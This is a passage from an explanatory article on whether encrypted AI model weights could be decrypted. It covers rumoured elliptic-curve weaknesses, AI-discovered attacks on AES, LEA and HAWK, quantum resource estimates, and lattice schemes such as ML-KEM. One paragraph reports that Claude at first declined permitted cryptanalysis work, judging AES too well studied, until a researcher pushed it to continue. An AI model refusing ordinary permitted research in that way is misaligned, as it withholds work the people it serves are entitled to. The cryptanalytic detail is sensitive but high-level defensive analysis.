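This reading could be wrong. The NSA had not previously approved P-256 or EdDSA for these networks, so the list might only repeat its existing rules. Chrome's plan is stronger evidence, because Google doesn't have to follow rules for military networks. It gave certification authorities just over three months to stop relying on P-256 but set no such deadline for RSA. Replacing keys that quickly is disruptive, so Google presumably has a reason to single out this curve. Together, the list and Chrome's plan make a weakness in 256-bit curves the most plausible explanation, though neither Google nor the NSA has confirmed it.

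P-256 and P-384 work in the same way, but an attack that weakens both could make P-256 unacceptable and still leave P-384 usable. For example, a hypothetical attack that took n^(1/3) steps, where the generic one takes n^(1/2), would reduce P-256 from 128 bits of security to about 85, and P-384 from 192 to 128. Valsorda regards P-384 and RSA only as stopgaps because attacks tend to improve.

The evidence that RSA is safe is weaker. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had a confidential briefing and warned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". He may have been advising people on what to replace, since quantum computers threaten both, rather than describing the discovery. Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, noted on 3 December that no AI company had publicly announced a break of RSA.

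In late November, Scott Aaronson had also reported a rumour, citing several sources, that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a way to factor large numbers in polynomial time on ordinary computers. BigGo Finance suggests that the rumour came from Google's proof about factoring. That explanation now looks less certain, because Anthropic and OpenAI did have secret results in cryptography, though these may not have concerned factoring.

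If Valsorda is right, recorded transfers of model weights are at risk. Many connections have used X25519 or P-256 alone to agree on a key, and an eavesdropper who recorded one could decrypt it by solving a single discrete logarithm. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" could mean that an attack is possible but too expensive for most organisations. An attack that cost $10 million per key would be too expensive to use on ordinary people's messages, but a state might pay that much for a frontier model that cost $100 million to train.

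The other risk is that someone computes Intel's P-256 root private key and forges attestation reports until key servers stop accepting that curve. The attacker would need to break only one key, so even a very expensive attack might be worthwhile.

### A faster attack on part of AES

Even if all elliptic-curve cryptography were broken, an attacker who had only the encrypted weights, without a recorded key exchange or a wrapped key, would still have to break AES. The cipher repeats the same scrambling step, called a round, 10 times in AES-128 and 14 times in AES-256. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has.

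Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best meet-in-the-middle attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128. In a meet-in-the-middle attack, the attacker builds a large table of patterns that the middle rounds can produce, then guesses part of the key, partly undoes the encryption and looks for a match in the table. One stage of the previous attack had to try 256 values and look up each one. Claude found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so a single lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with other shortcuts the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster.

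That takes 8 to 10 bits off the work, but the attack is still impractical. It needs 2^105 blocks chosen by the attacker and encrypted under the same key. A thief with the encrypted 2 TB file has about 2^37 blocks and didn't choose any of them. The attack also covers only seven of AES-128's ten rounds, and AES-256 has 14. In 2011, Andrey Bogdanov and colleagues published an attack on the full AES-256, but it saves less than two bits compared with trying every key.

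How Claude found the attack may matter more than the attack itself. Claude at first declined to work on the problem on the grounds that AES was too well studied to yield anything new. An Anthropic researcher then sent a few short messages telling it to look for original ideas. Three days later it had the fingerprint, and within about a week it had a complete attack, at a cost of about $100,000. Two researchers who were not experts in cryptography then spent nearly a month checking that the attack was correct.

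Checking took so long because nobody can run an attack that needs 2^105 blocks. The same model's attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, was easier to confirm because the researchers could run it from start to finish. If AI systems produce theoretical attacks faster than experts can check them, developers may have to decide whether to replace a cipher before anyone knows whether the attack on it works.

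Claude made a much larger improvement against LEA, a less studied cipher that is a standard for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Claude also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the Serpent cipher. Its improvements against the SHA-1 hash function and the Salsa20 cipher were less than tenfold. Anthropic expects AI systems to find important flaws in other ciphers that have had little scrutiny, which is a good reason for a developer to stay with AES even if a newer cipher is faster.

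To track this ability, Anthropic worked with researchers at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin to build CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers that anyone can use to test a language model. Anthropic says language models couldn't analyse even the most basic ciphers a year before Claude found these attacks. A public benchmark could show whether models keep improving at that pace, but it can't measure models that a company or government keeps private, such as those that found the weaknesses disclosed in December.

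## What could a quantum computer decrypt, and how soon?

A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography but would barely affect AES-256. No such machine exists yet, but the estimated number of quantum bits, or qubits, needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key fell from about a billion in 2012 to under a million by 2025. Some designs published in 2026 would need only tens of thousands, if engineers can build them.

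### Finding a period

Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors a number N by studying the powers of another number, g, modulo N. These powers always start to repeat. For N = 21 and g = 2, they go as follows:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2ˣ mod 21 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The pattern repeats every 6 steps, so 21 divides 2⁶ − 1, which equals (2³ − 1) × (2³ + 1), or 7 × 9. Euclid's method then finds the factors 7 and 3, as it does at the end of the number field sieve. Some choices of g fail, such as 4, because its powers repeat every 3 steps and 3 is odd, so it can't be halved. A random choice works at least half the time, according to *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026).

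For a 2,048-bit N, the period is usually hundreds of digits long, and no ordinary computer could list the powers until they repeat. A quantum computer finds the period without listing them:

1. It puts nine qubits into a superposition, a combination of all the exponents from 0 to 511. The range has to exceed N², which is 441.
2. It computes 2ˣ mod 21 for the whole combination in one pass. Reading the result at this point would give one random value.
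3. It applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the contributions of different exponents reinforce each other near multiples of 512/6 and largely cancel elsewhere.
4. It reads the nine qubits and gets, say, 427. An ordinary computer then finds that 427/512 is very close to 5/6, and the denominator is the period.

A reading of 171 would suggest 1/3, whose denominator only divides the period, so the attacker would run the computation again.

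The same method finds discrete logarithms. On the 19-point curve in the previous section, 3P + 2Q and 10P + Q gave the same point, which showed that Q = 7P. It follows that adding 7 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves any point aP + bQ unchanged. An ordinary computer has to search for two combinations that give the same point. A quantum computer puts all the pairs (a, b) into superposition and finds the repeating step (7, −1) directly, much as it finds the period of the powers of 2.

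Modern versions of Shor's algorithm treat factoring as a discrete logarithm. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) uses a method in which the logarithm is the sum of the two secret primes. Their product is public, so an attacker who learns the sum can find both primes with school algebra. For example, two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21 must be 3 and 7. The paper's method needs fewer multiplications than Shor's original one.

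### Physical and logical qubits

Estimates for these attacks typically assume that about one in every thousand operations on a physical qubit causes an error. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, the logic operations that account for most of the running time. A quantum computer therefore has to build each reliable logical qubit from many noisy physical ones. It repeatedly checks groups of physical qubits for errors, without reading the data they hold, and corrects any it finds. If the physical error rate is below a threshold, adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable.

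The surface code, the standard method of quantum error correction, needs only a flat grid in which each qubit interacts with its nearest neighbours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, uses 1,352 physical qubits for each logical qubit in active use, which reduces the logical qubit's error rate to about one in 10^15 per round of checks.

### Why the estimates fell

Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* puts the 2012 estimate for breaking RSA-2048 at a billion physical qubits. In 2019, Gidney and Ekerå reduced it to 20 million qubits running for eight hours, mainly through better algorithms. They used the discrete-logarithm method, along with lookup tables that merge several multiplications into one.

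In 2025, Gidney estimated, under the same hardware assumptions, that the computation would need fewer than a million physical qubits and take less than a week. Working modulo many small primes and keeping only the leading digits of the result reduced the number of logical qubits from 6,200 to about 1,400, a factor of about 4.4. A further factor of about 5 came from storing idle logical qubits in 430 physical qubits each and using fewer, smaller "factories" to supply Toffoli gates.

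Part of this improvement came from using a smaller computer for longer. The 2019 design needs 5.9 million qubit-days (qubits multiplied by days of running time) and the 2025 design needs about 4.5 million, so the total work fell by only about a quarter.

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. Most of the lower estimates from 2026 do change them:

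- *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) replaces the surface code with denser codes, called qLDPC codes, and needs fewer than 100,000 qubits for a month, or 139,000 for a week. But each qubit must connect to ten others, some of them far away on the chip.
- Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use individual atoms that lasers can move around, which makes distant connections easier. Atoms are slow, however. One round of error checks would take a millisecond, compared with a microsecond on superconducting chips.
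- Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the quantum computing company Alice & Bob, use "cat qubits", which strongly resist one of the two main kinds of error. Their code then has to correct only the other kind.

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) kept the ordinary grid and still reduced the requirement for breaking 256-bit elliptic curves nearly 20-fold, to under half a million qubits. They used better circuits for adding points on the curve and the same dense storage for idle qubits.

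| Estimate | Hardware | RSA-2048 | 256-bit curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting grid | 20 million qubits, 8 hours | – |
| Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting grid | Under 1 million, under a week | – |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | Superconducting, with long-range connections | Under 100,000, 1 month | – |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Superconducting grid | – | Under 500,000, 18–23 minutes |
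| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Movable atoms | 102,000, 97 days | 26,000, 10 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593, 3.1 days | 29,588, 1 hour |

The lowest figures depend on the most optimistic assumptions. Babbush and colleagues, who work mainly at Google, argue that half a million qubits on a simple grid may be easier to build than 100,000 with Pinnacle's connections. They add that nobody has simulated Pinnacle's codes extensively or found efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors occurred. The cat-qubit design assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without the rarer kind of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If it went only an hour, the design would need about 45,000 qubits. Even the 2025 estimate optimistically assumes that every qubit on the chip works, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*.

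Published estimates may also lag behind what researchers know. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits so that attackers couldn't use them, and published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. But according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an openly published design that needs similar resources followed within three months.

### Longer keys help very little

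A quantum computer would probably break P-256 before RSA-2048, although P-256 is harder for an ordinary computer to break. P-256 keys are much shorter, and the quantum attack on them takes 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates, compared with 6.5 billion for RSA-2048.

The NSA's stopgaps, 3,072-bit RSA and P-384, therefore offer little protection against a quantum computer. By Gidney's figures, moving from RSA-2048 to RSA-3072 raises the number of logical qubits by less than half and triples the number of gates. Moving from RSA-2048 to RSA-4096 makes the attack take about six times as long. At Babbush and colleagues' rate of about 4.5 logical qubits per bit, breaking P-384 would take around 1,700 logical qubits, compared with 1,200 for a 256-bit curve.

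### How large today's machines are

*Quantum Horizon* (June 2026) lists IBM's 1,121-qubit Condor and a 1,180-qubit array from Atom Computing among the largest machines. It reports 48 logical qubits on Quantinuum's Helios and up to 96 in a system from Harvard, MIT and QuEra. In November, *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* still put current devices at hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits.

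Babbush and colleagues' design is over 400 times larger than Condor. Atom-based machines look closer, since researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, about a quarter of the 26,000 that Cain and colleagues would use against P-256. But nobody has computed with that array, and the largest fault-tolerant operations on atoms used about 500 of them. Counts of logical qubits can also mislead, because a logical qubit that survives a short demonstration may be far too unreliable for millions of gates.

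Some companies' claims are hard to assess. Antipov reported on 29 November that Microsoft had lowered its estimate of the qubits needed to attack RSA from 16 million to between 400,000 and 600,000. Physicists doubt that Microsoft's quantum processor works as described, and the US defence research agency DARPA has direct access to the hardware to check.

### Forecasts and doubts

Forecasts range from a few years to never. In October 2026, Alice & Bob's *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* said that the first code-breaking machines could arrive "in a matter of years", though the company is trying to build one and has an interest in saying so. In July 2025, Gidney did not expect a large enough machine by 2030. Gidney still supported a US plan to phase out vulnerable cryptography after 2030 and ban it after 2035, so that security would not depend on slow progress. The final version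 of the plan, published in October 2026, keeps both dates, according to *Is RSA broken?*

Recht wrote in *Cryptopocalypse* (1 December 2026) that in the 32 years since Shor's discovery, nobody had used a quantum computer to factor a number larger than 15, though *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as factored. Recht also wrote that today's machines do nothing useful and that many people think a real quantum computer will never exist.

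The factoring record is a poor guide to progress, however. Pappalardo and colleagues explain that a machine without error correction can perform only thousands of operations, while an attack on RSA-2048 needs billions. The record could therefore stay near 21 for years while error correction improves, then rise quickly. By Gidney's figures, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes only about twice as many logical qubits and six times as many gates as factoring a 1,024-bit one. A developer who waited for a quantum computer to factor a 1,024-bit number before replacing RSA might have very little time to do so.

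Experiments have also weakened the oldest objection, that quantum states are too fragile for long computations. Theorists showed in the mid-1990s that error correction would work if error rates were below a certain threshold, and both superconducting and atom-based machines have now operated below it. Sceptics have a better argument about scale, because nobody has combined enough qubits, low enough error rates and fast enough decoders in one machine, and none of the new estimates shows that anyone can.

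Pappalardo and colleagues propose an earlier milestone, solving a 512-bit discrete logarithm with a short exponent. This would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes, and it would use every component of the full attack. An ordinary computer can also solve this problem, so reaching the milestone would not threaten any modern key.

### Grover's algorithm and AES-256

Shor's algorithm doesn't work on AES because the cipher has no known period to find. The best general quantum attack is Lov Grover's search algorithm, published in 1996. It needs only a way to check whether a key is right, such as decrypting the first block of the file and looking for a standard header.

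Suppose there are only four possible keys. The computer starts with all four in superposition, each with an amplitude of ½. An amplitude is a number whose square gives the probability of reading that key, so each key has a probability of ¼. One step of the algorithm has two parts:

1. The test flips the sign of the right key's amplitude, from ½ to −½. The average of the four amplitudes is now ¼.
2. The computer reflects every amplitude about that average, replacing each value v with 2 × ¼ − v. The three wrong keys go to 0 and the right key goes to 1.

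Reading the qubits now gives the right key with certainty. With N keys, each step initially adds about 2/√N to the right key's amplitude, so the search takes about 0.79 × √N steps. For AES-256, that is 2.7 × 10^38 steps, or roughly 2^128.

The steps must run in sequence because each one works on the amplitudes the previous step produced. Even if each step took a microsecond, the search would take about 8 × 10^24 years. A real step would take much longer because the computer has to run AES on logical qubits each time.

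Adding quantum computers speeds up a quantum search less than adding ordinary computers speeds up an ordinary one. If an attacker divides the keys equally among a million quantum computers, the search time falls by a factor of only 1,000, the square root of a million. Finishing in ten years at a microsecond per step would take about 7 × 10^47 machines. Christof Zalka proved in the 1990s that no quantum method can do substantially better in parallel without using the cipher's internal structure. A method that used the structure of AES might be faster, but nobody has published one that comes close to breaking the full cipher.

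At the same unrealistic speed, a million quantum computers would need about 460 years to find an AES-128 key. That smaller safety margin is a good reason to use AES-256 for weights that must stay secret for a long time.

### What happens to the 2 TB file

The encrypted weights would survive a quantum attack on their own, but the 32-byte data key might not.

| How the developer protected the data key | What a quantum attacker has to do |
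|---|---|
| Encrypted it with an RSA public key | Factor one number, which exposes every data key encrypted with that public key |
| Sent it over a connection that used X25519 or P-256 | Solve one discrete logarithm for each recorded connection |
| Encrypted it with another AES-256 key that never left the hardware security module | Search for an AES-256 key, which is infeasible |
| Split it into secret shares and delivered them by hand | Steal enough shares, since computing power doesn't help |

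A developer who needs public-key encryption can switch to a post-quantum scheme, but the leading ones rely on lattices, which have their own weaknesses.

The first quantum computers would probably be too scarce to decrypt everything that eavesdroppers have stored. At 18 minutes per key, Babbush and colleagues' machine could break about 80 connections a day, while the atomic machine could break about 36 a year. The owner of either machine would have to choose which recordings to decrypt, and a 2 TB transfer between an AI company's data centres would be easy to pick out by its size.

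## How secure are the lattice schemes that replace RSA and elliptic curves?

ML-KEM became the US standard for post-quantum key exchange in August 2024, and most developers will use it to protect a data key from quantum computers. No published attack comes close to breaking it. But in November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the algebraic structure behind ML-KEM's small keys. The company is now less confident in the long-term security of lattices with that structure.

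### Agreeing on a key with ML-KEM

ML-KEM is based on Module-LWE, a version of learning with errors (LWE) that uses polynomials in place of single numbers. A toy version could use polynomials with two coefficients, such as 31 + 62x. The coefficients wrap around at 100, and x² equals −1, so the product of two polynomials also has two coefficients.

| Step | Who | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
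| 1 | Recipient | Picks a random A | 31 + 62x |
| 2 | Recipient | Picks a small secret s | 1 − x |
| 3 | Recipient | Publishes A and t = As + e, with the small error e = −1 + x | t = 92 + 32x |
| 4 | Sender | Picks two random bits, 1 and 0, and writes each 1 as 50 | m = 50 + 0x |
| 5 | Sender | Picks a small r = 1 + x and sends u = Ar + 1 | u = 70 + 93x |
| 6 | Sender | Sends v = tr + x + m | v = 10 + 25x |
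| 7 | Recipient | Computes v − su | 47 + 2x |

The recipient rounds 47 to 50 and 2 to 0, which gives the bits 1 and 0. This works because tr and su both nearly equal Asr and differ only by products of small numbers. An eavesdropper sees A, t, u and v, but the errors hide s and r.

In the real scheme, each polynomial has 256 coefficients that wrap round at 3,329. A is a square grid of polynomials. Its number of rows, called the rank, is 2 in ML-KEM-512, 3 in ML-KEM-768 and 4 in ML-KEM-1024. The coefficients of v carry one random bit each, for a total of 256 bits.

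The sender hashes these bits together with the public key to get a 32-byte shared key and the randomness for r and the errors. After decrypting, the recipient repeats the encryption and checks that u and v match. If they don't, the recipient's software returns a useless random-looking key, so an attacker learns nothing by sending malformed ciphertexts. The sender can't choose the shared key, so a developer uses it to encrypt the data key with AES.

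### Estimating the security level

The public key defines a lattice in which the secret and the errors together form an unusually short vector. Attackers search for it by lattice reduction, which starts with long vectors that describe the lattice and combines them into shorter ones. Suppose the starting vectors are (7, 11) and (9, 16). Subtracting the first from the second gives (2, 5). Subtracting (2, 5) twice from (7, 11) gives (3, 1), and subtracting (3, 1) from (2, 5) gives (−1, 4). The short vectors (3, 1) and (−1, 4) describe the same lattice as the original pair.

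A few subtractions are enough in two dimensions, but ML-KEM's lattices have about a thousand or more, and subtraction alone leaves their vectors much too long. The standard method, BKZ, takes a block of β dimensions at a time, finds the shortest vector in it and uses that vector to shorten the others. Larger blocks give shorter vectors, but the best known way to search a block takes about 2^(0.292β) steps on an ordinary computer. The scheme's designers calculated how large β must be to recover the secret.

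| Scheme | Block size β | Estimated work | Work if 0.292 fell to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 403 | 2^118 | 2^101 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 625 | 2^183 | 2^156 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 877 | 2^256 | 2^219 |

These estimates are deliberately low, because they count only one search and ignore the memory it needs. By a fuller count, breaking ML-KEM-512 takes about 2^151 logic operations, slightly more than breaking AES-128. Even if search methods improved considerably, the largest version would still have a wide security margin, as the last column shows.

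The estimates also extrapolate far beyond benchmark results. In published benchmarks with secrets the size of ML-KEM-512's, researchers recovered only those with about ten nonzero numbers out of 512, whereas a real key has about 350.

### What the structure gives each side

The formula for how much computation BKZ needs doesn't account for the polynomial structure of ML-KEM's lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks essentially ignore this structure and treat the lattice as generic. ML-KEM's security level is therefore accurate only if the structure doesn't help the attacker.

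Structure makes keys smaller and computation faster. If x² = −1, multiplying a + bx by 31 + 62x gives (31a − 62b) + (62a + 31b)x, so two numbers determine all four entries of a 2 × 2 table. In ML-KEM-1024, 4,096 numbers replace a table of over a million. Most of the saving in key size has a different source, since software can regenerate even the full table from a short seed. It comes from multiplying polynomials, because each product gives 256 numbers in which to hide message bits, while a product of two vectors in plain LWE gives only one. FrodoKEM, the main plain LWE scheme, needs eight secrets at once to carry enough bits, and its largest public key is 21.5 KB, compared with 1.6 KB for ML-KEM-1024.

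The structure gives an attacker a symmetry. Multiplying a short vector by x gives another vector of the same length, so each short vector comes with a family of related ones. This has already weakened lattices of rank 1, called ideal lattices. Gentry's original homomorphic encryption scheme relied on them, and a quantum computer could break it in polynomial time. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the speed of the attack depends on a conjecture in number theory that has overwhelming evidence, and no expert would now recommend ideal lattices as a foundation for security.

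The attack on ideal lattices also makes a proof that had supported structured schemes less reassuring. The proof shows that Ring-LWE, the rank-1 version of Module-LWE, is hard if the worst cases of certain ideal-lattice problems are hard. Cryptographers had some reason to think ML-KEM was safer, because the known attacks on ideal lattices did not carry over to rank 2 and above.

### Two candidates that failed

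SIKE was a candidate in the contest that produced ML-KEM. Its secret was a path between elliptic curves, an idea cryptographers had known since 2011. In July 2022 the US standards institute NIST chose SIKE for a fourth round of review. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on an ordinary computer. They combined a theorem from 1997 with extra points that each user published as part of the key. They used neither AI nor a quantum computer, and their attack would have worked just as well on encrypted traffic recorded years earlier.

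HAWK's failure was less complete. HAWK was a candidate for post-quantum signatures, so breaking it would let an attacker forge signatures but not decrypt stolen weights. It disguises a very regular lattice with a secret change of coordinates, and an attacker has to recognise the original lattice. Researchers had proved that an attacker could do this faster with a certain kind of symmetry, which maps the lattice onto itself, as a quarter turn does for a square grid. They didn't know whether anyone could find a suitable symmetry in HAWK's lattice.

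In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on the lattice signature scheme HAWK that halves its effective key size. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack cuts the estimated work from 2^64 to 2^38 operations. At a billion operations a second, that would take about five minutes instead of 585 years. HAWK's larger keys remain impractical to attack.

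The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the crucial idea before another found a way to use it.

HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme because keys large enough to resist the attack would make it too inefficient to compete. Their account in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* makes the AI's contribution look smaller. Three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and two of the researchers who worked on them were only one modest step short. A human reached similar results later the same week. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says the team had accepted extra risk for efficiency and went "one step too far". This suggests that HAWK would have failed anyway, and that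 the AI brought the discovery forward, perhaps by only a few days.

### The lattice results of 30 November

Some earlier claims against lattices had failed. In 2024 Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that, as Aaronson explained in *That IACR preprint*, would have left the main lattice schemes one further improvement away from a break. Other researchers soon found a bug. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* describes a claim from May 2026 whose calculation gave the same answer whatever the secret key was. Another claimed quantum attack was refuted in August, according to fprox, in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*

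Anthropic's result has a firmer basis. The company released four papers on lattices with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, as Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) notes. Unreleased Claude models did the research. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for module lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. For polynomials with n coefficients and rank k, CIRG, the cryptographers' review group, gives the running time as roughly

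n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, this is n^(O(log n)), which mathematicians call quasi-polynomial. The table shows how slowly such a function grows, taking logarithms to base 2 and leaving out poly(k).

| Coefficients n | Polynomial, n² | Quasi-polynomial, n^(log n) | Exponential, 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^16 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^20 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
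| 65,536 | 2^32 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |

The factor left out of the table protects ML-KEM. It multiplies the exponent, so the cost grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512, the smallest version. For n = 256, the basic exponent is 64, so the rank and the hidden constants must multiply it by more than 15. Researchers would have to reduce that multiplier to below 2 to match the 2^118 estimate for ordinary lattice reduction.

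All three versions of ML-KEM also keep n at 256 and become stronger by raising the rank, which makes the new attack slower. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, so it is more relevant to schemes that grow by using longer polynomials. These include the signature scheme FN-DSA, with 512 or 1,024 coefficients, and the homomorphic schemes that could run a model on encrypted weights, which have rank 1 and as many as 65,536 coefficients.

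A few hours before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He expected cryptographers to fall back on plain LWE, and had asked in 2022 why they didn't accept its larger keys. After reading the paper, he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources the attack needs at higher rank, according to Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. This caveat applies to ML-KEM. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break.

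Anthropic drew different conclusions about structured and unstructured lattices. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic says it has less long-term confidence in ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA because of the algorithm, but still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms available. The other three papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported no better quantum attack on those lattices, and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme.

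The case for leaving RSA and elliptic curves still holds, because a far smaller quantum computer could break them. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and choosing the highest security level that an application can support. For a developer wrapping a data key, choosing ML-KEM-1024 over ML-KEM-512 makes the public key only 768 bytes larger. Ryan advises those who already use ML-KEM to change nothing for now, because replacing keys in a hurry could introduce mistakes. Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027. The weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December concern older cryptography, which is another reason to move quickly.

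### Slightly faster classical attacks

A separate group of attacks runs on ordinary computers and uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Finding an LWE secret can be written as a logic puzzle because a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. If the puzzle has N parts, OpenAI's method solves it in about 2^(N/√log N) steps instead of 2^N. This speedup is so small that an inefficient translation into a puzzle would cancel it.

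Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, works through such a translation in a paper that ChatGPT wrote under his direction:

1. The secret consists of zeros and ones, and the errors lie in a known, narrow range. The attacker can then replace the large modulus with a smaller one without losing the information that identifies the secret.
2. The attacker writes the equations as a network of yes-or-no constraints. Multiplying polynomials in the obvious way would take about n² constraints, but a transform brings the number down to roughly n times the number of bits in the smaller modulus.
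3. OpenAI's method searches the network for values that satisfy all the constraints.

If the errors stay small enough as n grows, the new attack's running time is slightly less than exponential. Standard lattice reduction takes exponential time for these settings, so the new attack is faster once n is large enough. But it starts to save work only at astronomical sizes, and Smart gives no practical size at which it would be faster than BKZ. The attack also depends on theorems from other papers, and its basic form assumes a simpler secret than ML-KEM's.

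There has also been progress against plain LWE. In September 2026, before OpenAI's announcement, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proved that a classical algorithm can solve some versions in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)). The analysis covers unstructured LWE and doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM. The improvement comes from dividing the exponent by ln ln n, which is only about 1.9 for n = 976, the size used in FrodoKEM's middle version. For that divisor to double, n would have to exceed 10^20. Both results contradict the idea that these problems must take fully exponential time, but neither gives developers a reason to change key sizes.

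### Alternatives to structured lattices

A developer who doesn't want to depend on structured lattices can choose FrodoKEM or a scheme based on error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the recipient can repair errors. In Classic McEliece, which builds on a scheme Robert McEliece published in 1978, the sender deliberately adds errors. The public key describes a code that looks random, and only the recipient knows the hidden pattern that makes the errors easy to remove.

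The table compares the largest version of each scheme.

| Scheme | Hard problem | Public key | Ciphertext | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-1024 | Module-LWE | 1.6 KB | 1.6 KB | US standard since 2024 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | Plain LWE | 21.5 KB | About 22 KB | NIST dropped it in 2022; Germany's security agency recommends it |
| HQC-256 | Decoding structured codes | 7.2 KB | 14.4 KB | NIST chose it in 2025 as a backup to ML-KEM |
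| Classic McEliece | Decoding codes that look random | 1.36 MB | 0.2 KB | NIST passed over it in 2025; Germany's security agency recommends it |

The larger keys are a serious burden for a web server that opens thousands of connections a second. They hardly matter to a developer sending a 2 TB file, since even the McEliece key is less than a millionth of the file's size, so the usual argument for structure is much weaker for model weights than for web traffic. Finding hardware security modules and audited software that support the alternatives may be harder than storing their keys.

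FrodoKEM removes the structure but still relies on LWE. ML-KEM's equations are a special case of LWE equations, so a sufficiently general attack on plain LWE could break both schemes. HQC uses different mathematics, and fprox notes that the attack claimed in August would not have affected HQC even if correct. But HQC's keys are fairly small because its codes have a repeating pattern, similar to the structure of ML-KEM's polynomials, and that pattern might also help an attacker.

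Classic McEliece has the longest record, and nearly half a century of attacks has changed its estimated security very little. Its security still depends on the assumption that nobody can detect the pattern hidden in the public key. CIRG wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more schemes based on different designs, even if they are less efficient. Experts would also need to study each one, because a new problem can look safe for a decade, as SIKE's did, when few people know the mathematics needed to attack it.

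### Is surviving AI cryptanalysis evidence of strength?

Anthropic's models failed to find better attacks on unstructured lattices, which CIRG regards as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. The same models found a new attack on structured lattices, so they were evidently capable of serious work on the subject. The strength of this evidence depends on how thorough the search was, and CIRG has asked AI companies to report what they attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort went into each. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Claude found its attack on shortened AES only days after declining to look for one.

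Other work suggests that AI breaks the designs built on a hard problem more readily than the problem itself. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents search for flaws in published schemes and found eight schemes that did not meet their stated claims. Every failure was "one level above the assumption it rests on". In one case, the agents extended a published attack to recover the old decryption key in an updatable encryption scheme, which moves stored data to a new key without decrypting it. A developer might want to use such a scheme to change the key to a 2 TB file. ML-KEM's design is simpler and has had far more scrutiny, so these failures are a stronger argument against using newer lattice tools than against using ML-KEM.

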